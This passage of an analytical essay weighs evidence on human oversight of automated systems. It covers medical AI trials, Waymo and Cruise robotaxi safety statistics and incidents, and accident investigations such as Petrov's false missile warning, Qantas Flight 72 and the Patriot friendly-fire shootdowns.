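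Because of this gap, the ratings can't show why the doctors made optimal decisions only about 67% of the time. Suppose doctors who ignored the advice made optimal decisions 60% of the time, and those who read it matched the AI's 77%. If 42% of doctors read it, the average would be about 67%. In that case, the clinic should keep the doctors and move the advice to the top of the screen. But the average could also be 67% if every doctor read the advice and many wrongly rejected it, which would support Emanuel and Baker-Butler.

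Shahriar raises further problems in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health took part in the rating, and eight of its employees co-wrote the paper. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two raters differed so much that a third had to join them, even though most of the complaints were simple, such as coughs and urinary symptoms.

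He also explains how the researchers arrived at 461 visits. They started with 1,023 and kept the 733 with common complaints. They then removed 94 with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything, and 45 in which the clinician wasn't a physician. The AI therefore produced a usable recommendation in at most 506 of the 1,023 visits, or about half. Even if its recommendations were better than the doctors' in that half, the clinic would still need doctors for the rest. The study is better evidence for dividing cases between AI and doctors than for running a clinic without doctors.

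### Better plans and unchanged health

The raters in the Cedars-Sinai study judged recommendations, and nobody measured whether patients got better. Studies of medical AI use three kinds of outcome that are easy to confuse. The first is agreement with a guideline or with expert opinion. The second is correct diagnosis, which researchers can check only against something more reliable, such as a biopsy. The third is patient health, including whether a patient recovers, has a complication or dies.

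Agreement between clinicians and an AI is the easiest result to measure, but also the easiest to misread. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study of 102,059 online primary-care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits, and its first suggestion in 60.9%. But they could see the list before choosing, so some may have copied from it, which would make the AI look accurate even when it and the clinician were both wrong.

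Following a guideline isn't always best for a patient either. Guidelines are based on trials of particular populations, and many patients have several illnesses at once or want something other than what the trial measured. In a commentary summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman therefore argue that departing from "the technically correct answer is often good medicine". If so, a doctor who overrides the AI could lower a guideline score and still help the patient, but a doctor who departs from the guideline through ignorance or habit would get the same score.

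In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, clinicians made the decisions, some with help from a language model. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* reports that the AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the trial's main measure of patients' health. In an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to Nairobi clinics, Korom and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. The number of patients who later said they were no better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

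Treatment plans can improve without much effect on patients' health. Suppose AI corrects the plans of 100 patients out of 1,000. If 80 of those 100 have a minor infection that would have cleared up anyway, and another 10 can't get the recommended drug, only 10 benefit. The share of all patients whose treatment fails might then fall from 5% to 4%. By the formula for comparing two systems, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Documentation can also improve without any change in treatment, if clinicians were already giving the right treatment but not writing it down.

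Ranji uses the trial to caution against the JAMA argument, much of which depends on measures like these. He notes that hospitals spent decades learning that better scores on measurable processes don't guarantee better care. The same caution applies to arguments for keeping doctors. If plans can look better without making patients healthier, then a doctor who makes the plans look better, or slightly worse, may have no effect on patients' health.

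### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence from breast screening is stronger because researchers can later find out which women had cancer. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them.

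Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

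Detecting more cancers at screening doesn't always help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include cancers that the screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing an effect on deaths would probably take even more women and many years.

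The trial tested AI-supported reading in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It shows that a screening programme can remove many second readings without an apparent loss, and perhaps with a gain, but it didn't test removing the last radiologist. The second reader mostly repeats someone else's work, whereas the last reader is the only person who could notice a cancer the AI overlooks.

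The radiologists in this trial also found more cancers with AI than without it, which fits the average result of the laboratory experiments. No group's scans were read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's reading or made it worse.

### Screening without a human reader

Fully automated reading has gone furthest in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system…* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested a system in ordinary primary-care clinics. Staff photographed the patient's eyes, and the software either referred the patient to a specialist or advised another test in a year, without a doctor checking the images. The software caught 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

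It therefore missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral. A good specialist might miss fewer, but many people with diabetes never see one. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an automated examination at their usual clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of the patients in whom the software found signs of disease, 64% saw a specialist.

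Together, these results suggest how software can lead to more diagnoses than a specialist despite being less accurate. Suppose 100 patients have the disease. If only 22 go to a specialist who never misses it, 22 get a diagnosis. If software examines all 100, it flags 87, of whom about 56 see a specialist. This calculation combines results from adults and young people, and neither study measured whether anyone kept their sight. Still, comparing the software's accuracy with a specialist's leaves out the patients whom no specialist would have examined.

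The usual proposal for chest X-rays is to let AI clear those it classifies as normal with high confidence and leave the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, using X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software would have cleared the X-rays of 130 patients. Specialist radiologists judged 120 of these normal and ten abnormal, including one with a critical abnormality. The hospitals' original reports had missed critical abnormalities in more than 6% of the 617 patients who had them.

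The software missed far fewer critical cases than the radiologists had, mainly because it sent 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays (91%) to a person. It would therefore have saved little work, though it would save more at a clinic with more healthy patients. The study was also too small to show how safely the software clears X-rays. The software missed one of 617 critical cases, so its true miss rate could be as high as about one in 130. The researchers used stored X-rays, so no patient went home because of the software's answer.

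The closest thing to a direct test of adding a person comes from mammograms. Dembrower and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers then worked out how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found:

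| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 261 |
| AI and two radiologists | 269 |

AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists. AI with one radiologist would have found 15 more than AI alone, or one for every 3,700 mammograms the radiologist read. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how much harm a later diagnosis would have done.

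The extra cancers are a counterexample to any general rule that adding a doctor to good AI makes results worse. The radiologist helped because the programme let her add flags but not remove the AI's. She couldn't make the programme miss a cancer that the AI had found, except by influencing the discussion afterwards. In many of the laboratory experiments, by contrast, the person made the final decision and could reject a correct answer from the machine. However, each extra flag in the Swedish arrangement creates more work and may worry a healthy woman.

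Even the AI-only result depended on people, because radiologists discussed every mammogram the software flagged. Only its decisions to clear patients would have taken effect without a human decision. Most proposals for automated screening work this way, so their most serious errors would be among the patients the software clears.

### The comparison nobody has made

The JAMA argument needs a comparison of AI alone with doctors who use AI, measured by patients' health. The studies cover most of the neighbouring comparisons:

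| Comparison | Agreement or expert ratings | Correct diagnosis | Patient health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with AI against doctor without | Kenyan trial: better plans with AI | Swedish trial: more cancers found with AI | Kenyan trial: no effect on treatment failure. Swedish trial: no significant difference in interval cancers |
| AI alone against doctor without AI | Cedars-Sinai, if the doctors didn't read the advice: AI rated higher | Dembrower and colleagues: about equal | Insulin trial: right dose reached sooner with AI, in 32 patients |
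| AI alone against doctor with AI | Cedars-Sinai, if the doctors did read it: AI rated higher | Dembrower and colleagues: more cancers found with a radiologist | None of these studies |

Neither side has cited a trial that would fill the last gap. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) tabulates recent studies that compare AI with doctors and notes that most rely on simulated or written cases, which do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Emanuel and his co-authors can reply that the evidence is missing partly because rules on liability, regulation and payment make AI-only care hard to test. That is a good reason to allow careful trials, but it isn't evidence of how they would turn out.

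Online urgent care would be a practical setting for a first trial. A clinic could take the visits in which the AI is confident, randomly assign patients to AI alone or to a doctor who has to read the AI's recommendation first, and count how many in each group need further treatment within two weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 4.5%, the trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group. That is large but feasible, since one study of online primary care covered 102,059 visits.

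For safety, a doctor could review each AI-only case within an hour and call the patient back if the recommendation was dangerous. But the trial would then test AI with a human on the loop, and how often the doctor had to call would be one of its most useful results. Even 28,000 patients in each group would be too few to compare how often the rarest disasters happen.

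## The road record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have a far longer record than any medical trial could produce. By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's safety page. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

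This record compares a fully automated system with people driving on their own. It is therefore better evidence about how well anyone can know the rate of rare failures than about whether human involvement reduces that rate.

### Building a human benchmark

To judge Waymo's crashes, we need to know how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates and divides the number of crashes by the miles people drove there, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.

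Waymo then adjusts for location, because crash rates differ a lot between and within cities. In its benchmark, human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo weights each district by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

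The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Dividing crashes by total miles gives one crash per 200 miles, so a robotaxi that also crashed after 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as either driver. Counting vehicles gives all three the same rate.

Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because it lacks the necessary data on human driving. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. An insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo addressed part of this problem by comparing 25 million driverless miles with human driving in cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than the human-driven cars.

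Waymo did most of this analysis itself, in papers that went through peer review. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers complaints about secrecy by pointing out that anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, has now done its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

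The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles and Waymo puts it at 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap between the two benchmarks, but in San Francisco it would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. The rest of the gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars work.

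This matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. If the true rate there were 1.9, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71%, not the 82% it reports. That is still a large reduction, but the choice of benchmark changes the estimate by more than chance is likely to.

### From scrapes to deaths

Minor crashes are the most common, but they are hard to compare between driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, American rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact that might have caused damage, while human drivers leave about 60% of property-damage-only crashes unreported. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

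Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in judging which crashes people would report.

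For more serious crashes, Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

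The interval in the last row is simple to calculate. If a fleet would average m serious crashes over this distance, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, a formula called the *Poisson distribution*. The upper limit is the value of m at which three or fewer crashes would have only a 2.5% chance:

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025

This gives an upper limit for m of about 8.8. The lower limit is about 0.6, the value at which three or more crashes would have only a 2.5% chance. Dividing both limits by the 58 expected crashes gives 15% and 1% of the human rate, or reductions of 85% and 99%.

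So Waymo's cars almost certainly have fewer serious crashes than average drivers on these roads. Chance could explain the difference only if the benchmark were more than six times too high. But the size of the remaining risk is uncertain, because the upper limit of 8.8 is more than 14 times the lower limit of 0.6. For injuries of any kind, the upper limit is only about a third higher than the lower one.

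One more crash can also change a count of three noticeably, whoever caused it. In July 2026, after the period these figures cover, a car in Los Angeles hit and seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. With four crashes against the same 58, the reduction would be 93%, with an interval of 82% to 98%.

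A different benchmark can reverse the result. A report by a Hunter College research programme and the group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers and found that Waymo had 1.5 times their rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. The newsletter Changing Lanes disputes this finding. The ratio is based on only three crashes, so it is compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 4.4. Combined with Waymo's figures, it would mean that New York's ride-hail drivers have serious crashes less than a tenth as often as average drivers in Waymo's cities. Professional drivers may well be safer than average, but such a large gap suggests that the two sources count serious crashes differently.

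Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* describes two fatal crashes involving Waymos in their first 200 million miles or so. In one, a reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then killed the motorcyclist. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

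If those three are the only ones, Waymo's rate of fatal crashes could be anywhere from 90% below the human rate to 46% above it. There is no sign that the robotaxi was at fault in any of the three, but human drivers' totals also include crashes that other people caused, so excluding such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told The New Republic (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*) that Waymo would need to drive about a billion miles to establish whether its rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of average drivers. Average drivers would be in about 22 fatal crashes over that distance, so ten for Waymo would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles to judge its effect on deaths, and it has withdrawn an earlier claim that it was already reducing them.

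Waymo has also tried to learn about deaths by simulating fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but because it was built from human crashes, it can't include a fatal mistake that only a machine would make.

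### Failures that a crash rate misses

Machines do make some unusual mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's own apparent errors involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. In one case, a routing mistake took a car onto a freeway it wasn't ready to use, where it stopped in a lane just beyond an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

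Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing hits its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. This keeps the comparison fair but omits some of the harm that a badly placed car can cause. The comparison may also omit cases in which a car blocks an ambulance. Hawkins, in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, describes one such case in Austin and notes that federal crash data rarely include them.

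The best-known failure involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash from investigators' reports. Nearly five seconds before the car hit the woman, its predictions of her path and the other driver's were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't check for one. When she entered the car's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would still have avoided hitting her, but the car sped up slightly. After the impact, it wrongly registered a side collision and stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again,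 although a camera showed her legs throughout.

The investigators found no hardware or software that had broken down. The cars shared a rule for pulling over after a crash, so another Cruise car could have done the same. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already moving. According to Koopman, the remote staff seem to have understood at once that the car had dragged the woman, while Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work this out the next morning.

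Cruise then misled the people who were supposed to correct the system. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a video call the next morning with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Cruise's employees didn't mention the dragging, which was shown in a part of their video that failed to play. The company's written report also left it out. Cruise gave NHTSA the complete video that day but did not correct its account in another report ten days later.

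California revoked Cruise's permit, and the company stopped operating. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), and the company later paid a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). A crash rate would have counted the collision once, whether or not the car then dragged the woman. Regulators needed an honest description of that one case to learn what was wrong with the software.

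Waymo's cars had a different shared fault. In late 2025, they repeatedly passed school buses in Austin that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district noticed because its buses carry cameras. According to the anonymous incident tracker Humanoid Liability, Waymo updated the software on 17 November, but the problem continued, and NHTSA asked why the update had failed. Waymo then issued a recall, which meant sending every car new software while the fleet kept driving.

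Passing a stopped bus usually causes no crash, so these violations didn't affect the injury rate, but any one of them could have killed a child. A human driver fined for this offence may learn from it, but other drivers don't. One update can correct thousands of robotaxis, but if it fails, they all keep the same fault.

Some shared faults stop many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions across the city. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm this first. So many requests arrived at the same time that staff answered late. The stalled cars blocked streets, which made the problem obvious to people nearby. Waymo suspended its service and later gave the cars better information about power cuts.

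In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways. The stoppage seems to have caused several crashes, according to Understanding AI. The cars probably stopped for a shared reason, but outsiders know little about what it was or how it was fixed, because the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data.

### Remote assistance

The staff who answered requests from Waymo's cars during the power cut were providing *remote assistance*, in which a person gives the car information about an unusual scene while the software keeps driving. In *remote operation*, a person steers or brakes the car from a distance. The federal crash data that Teoh and colleagues used don't distinguish between the two.

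A remote assistant is not a human in the loop, because most of the car's decisions take effect without anyone's approval. Unlike a driver who watches the road and can brake at any moment, an assistant may not be looking when something goes wrong. This arrangement resembles the reject rule and has the same weakness, because the car sends no request for help when it makes a wrong decision with high confidence.

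After its crash, Cruise's car moved without waiting for help and dragged a pedestrian. Koopman writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging. Requiring that confirmation would have put a human in the loop for one rare and dangerous decision without slowing ordinary driving.

But a stopped car can also cause harm. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. A person who could see the foot might have freed him sooner, so remote staff need the authority to move a car as well as to keep it still.

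The people who answer the cars' requests for help also need to be available when many cars have the same problem. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. About 25 people would be busy at any time. If a power cut caused 1,000 of those cars to send a request every five minutes, those cars alone would keep 100 people busy. A company that staffed for an average day would have too few people during the power cut.

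Waymo's record includes whatever its remote assistants contribute, so it is evidence for driverless cars with this support and doesn't show how safe they would be without it.

### Cars that a driver must supervise

Many cars on sale, such as those with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer and brake by themselves as long as a driver watches and is ready to take over. The driver is a human on the loop, so comparing these cars with driverless ones might seem to show what supervision adds.

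The published data don't allow that comparison. American companies have to report certain crashes in which automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact, but no national rule requires them to report miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Even when a company publishes both crashes and miles, its drivers choose when to use the system. If they use it mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, the system can look safer than ordinary driving even if it has no effect on safety, just as Hinton's AI surgeon could have scored higher by treating easier patients.

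The results also reflect the combined performance of the driver and the software. If a driver prevents a crash by taking over, the software's failure may not be recorded. If a crash follows a takeover, either could be at fault. To separate the driver's contribution from the software's, researchers would need records of takeovers and a good estimate of what would have happened without them.

The fairest test would compare the same cars with and without a supervising driver. Waymo has operated both ways. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would or might have reported 89 of its crashes. Of these, 64 happened in driverless operation, and nearly all the others happened with someone in the driver's seat. But Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars. Cars with test drivers may also run newer software and drive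 harder routes, and a fair comparison would have to account for that.

A supervisor can even cause a crash. In January 2026, a safety driver for the company May Mobility fell asleep in Atlanta with his hand resting on the steering wheel. The car couldn't steer and hit a fire hydrant, according to Understanding AI. One case says nothing about how often this happens, but it fits Bainbridge's warning about asking people to watch a machine that rarely needs them. (Accident investigators have studied the opposite outcome too, in a 2018 Uber test-car crash whose driver failed to prevent a death.)

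Differences in reporting also make it hard to compare companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that there is no common standard for their safety claims. Tesla, for instance, removes nearly all the important details from the public versions of its robotaxi crash reports. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale" but wants better federal data. His researchers recommend that every company report its miles by month and place, and whether a driver was supervising.

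### The cost of waiting for safer cars

People die in ordinary crashes while regulators wait for better evidence or better driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, estimated how many deaths that delay could cause. It compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly every scenario over 15 years and in every scenario over 30 years. In some scenarios, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

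Suppose human drivers kill 200 people a year on trips that driverless cars could take over at once. The first driverless cars are 10% safer than human drivers and improve by ten percentage points a year, so they are 90% safer by the ninth year. They save 20 lives in the first year, 40 in the second, and so on up to 160 in the eighth, for a total of 720. A regulator who waits until the cars are 90% safer saves none of those lives, and saves no more in later years than one who allowed the cars from the start.

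The result depends on the cars continuing to improve. If early introduction left them stuck at 10%, perhaps because companies had less reason to improve a product they could already sell, it would save only 20 lives a year. Waiting would save 180 a year from the ninth year, so the totals would be equal at the end of that year, and waiting would have saved more lives at any point after that.

It also depends on the first cars being safer. If they were 10% more dangerous but improved at the same rate, they would cause 20 extra deaths in the first year and prevent none in the second. A regulator should then wait two years, unless the cars could improve only by driving on public roads. But showing from deaths alone that a car is 10% safer would take tens of billions of miles of driving, so a regulator applying the 10% rule would have to rely on injuries, simulations and judgement.

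Waymo is now well past that threshold for injuries, so the case for its cars on the roads where they already drive doesn't depend on Kalra and Groves's argument. The evidence that the cars keep improving is weaker. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% both at the end of 2025 and six months later, after another 100 million miles, which suggests the newer miles were about as safe as the older ones. Waymo was expanding over those six months, so improvements in the software may have offset harder conditions. Most of its driving has been in places with little snow, and it suspended service in San Antonio after a flood swept away one of its cars.

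More driving could also cancel the benefit. If cars that are 10% safer per mile lead people to travel 11% farther, they cause as many crashes as before. Cars with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced to cause as many injury crashes.

An early disaster could also lead to more deaths by turning the public or regulators against better cars. In the example, delaying the 90% cars by five years would lead to 900 additional deaths, more than the 720 that early introduction prevented. Early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a delay was above 80%. Cruise's failure ended its own service, but Waymo's driverless miles grew rapidly over the following year.

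## Accident investigations: people who prevented failures and people who missed them

Waymo's crash rates can't show whether a person watching a machine would stop its worst mistakes. Accident investigators study individual failures closely enough to establish what the machine did, what the people in charge could see and how long they had to act. Their reports help explain why a human check worked in one case and failed in another, but not how often such checks work.

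### A false missile warning

According to the US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty on 26 September 1983 at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system for detecting nuclear attack. Shortly after midnight, its computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have needed much of that time to respond, so Petrov had only minutes to decide what to report. He correctly reported a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors.

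Petrov had little direct evidence against the warning. Ground radar showed no missiles, but it couldn't have detected them so early. He did know things that the computers didn't take into account. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and he didn't fully trust Oko, which was new.

The low base rate of nuclear attacks also supported his judgment. If a real attack came on one night in 100,000 and Oko gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, only about 1% of its warnings would be real. If false alarms always showed this few missiles, but only one real attack in 20 began with so few, the chance that this warning was real would fall to about one in 2,000. Petrov later put the odds at about even. An officer who dismissed every warning because attacks are rare would also have been right that night, but he would have dismissed a real attack too.

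It isn't clear that Petrov prevented a war. He couldn't launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. American officers had dismissed false alarms in 1979 and 1980 after checking other sensors. No Soviet investigation of the 1983 alarm is public, so the story comes largely from the recollections of Petrov and other officers.

### Qantas Flight 72

Qantas Flight 72 is much better documented. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published a detailed report on it, *In-flight upset* (2011). The Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board.

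The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, altitude and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. At 37,000 feet, one unit began sending bursts of wrong numbers without marking them as invalid. The flight computers were supposed to filter these out. When one angle-of-attack reading differed sharply from the others, they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading. But if a second false reading arrived exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it. This happened two minutes after the fault began, and the computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

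The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It dropped 690 feet in 23 seconds. A smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. The first dive threw most people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at the nearest suitable airport 50 minutes later.

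In the two minutes before the first dive, the pilots received stall warnings, overspeed warnings, and many other messages. The captain's display fluctuated, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments didn't, so the captain flew by those. The crew could have prevented the dive only by switching off the faulty unit's air data, and they received no message instructing them to do so. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect them to work this out in time.

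*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the American aviation regulator, the FAA, includes the flight among 14 accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome. The ATSB gives the pilots a smaller role. It praises the captain for reacting promptly and not overcorrecting, since overcorrecting could have injured more people, but considers it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed the aircraft. Each wrong command lasted about two seconds, and after two dives the computers switched to a mode that made a third unlikely.

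The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006. That crew switched it off after 30 minutes, and technicians tested it and found nothing wrong. After the 2008 accident, Airbus gave pilots a procedure for the fault. When another Qantas aircraft developed the same fault that December, the crew switched off the air data within 28 seconds. Airbus then redesigned the software so that the same readings could no longer cause a dive. The 2008 dive was the only known one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, so no practical amount of testing before the aircraft entered service could have been expected to reveal the fault by chance.

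### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army used Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on Patriot in the 1970s, explains in a 2017 paper for CNAS, an American defence think tank, that the system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In automatic mode, the operators' main power is to stop an engagement.

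In March and April 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three aircrew, Fox News reported. A Patriot battery also wrongly tracked a third jet, whose pilot attacked a radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory says the two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which implies 11 engagements in total. With so few, the true rate of mistaken shootdowns could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

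Patriot classified the British jet, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's friend-or-foe signal should have prevented this, but the battery didn't receive a valid one. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They saw the aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, and some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, which made it harder to check with anyone else.

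In the second shootdown, an officer seems not to have understood what their order would do. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* that a false missile track appeared and the officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case they were needed. Because the battery was in automatic mode, making them ready was enough for them to fire.

In a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic". The board noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it criticised the identification equipment and the lack of shared data from other sensors. In SpaceNews's summary, the board thought that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. According to an Army briefing reported in Government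 Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

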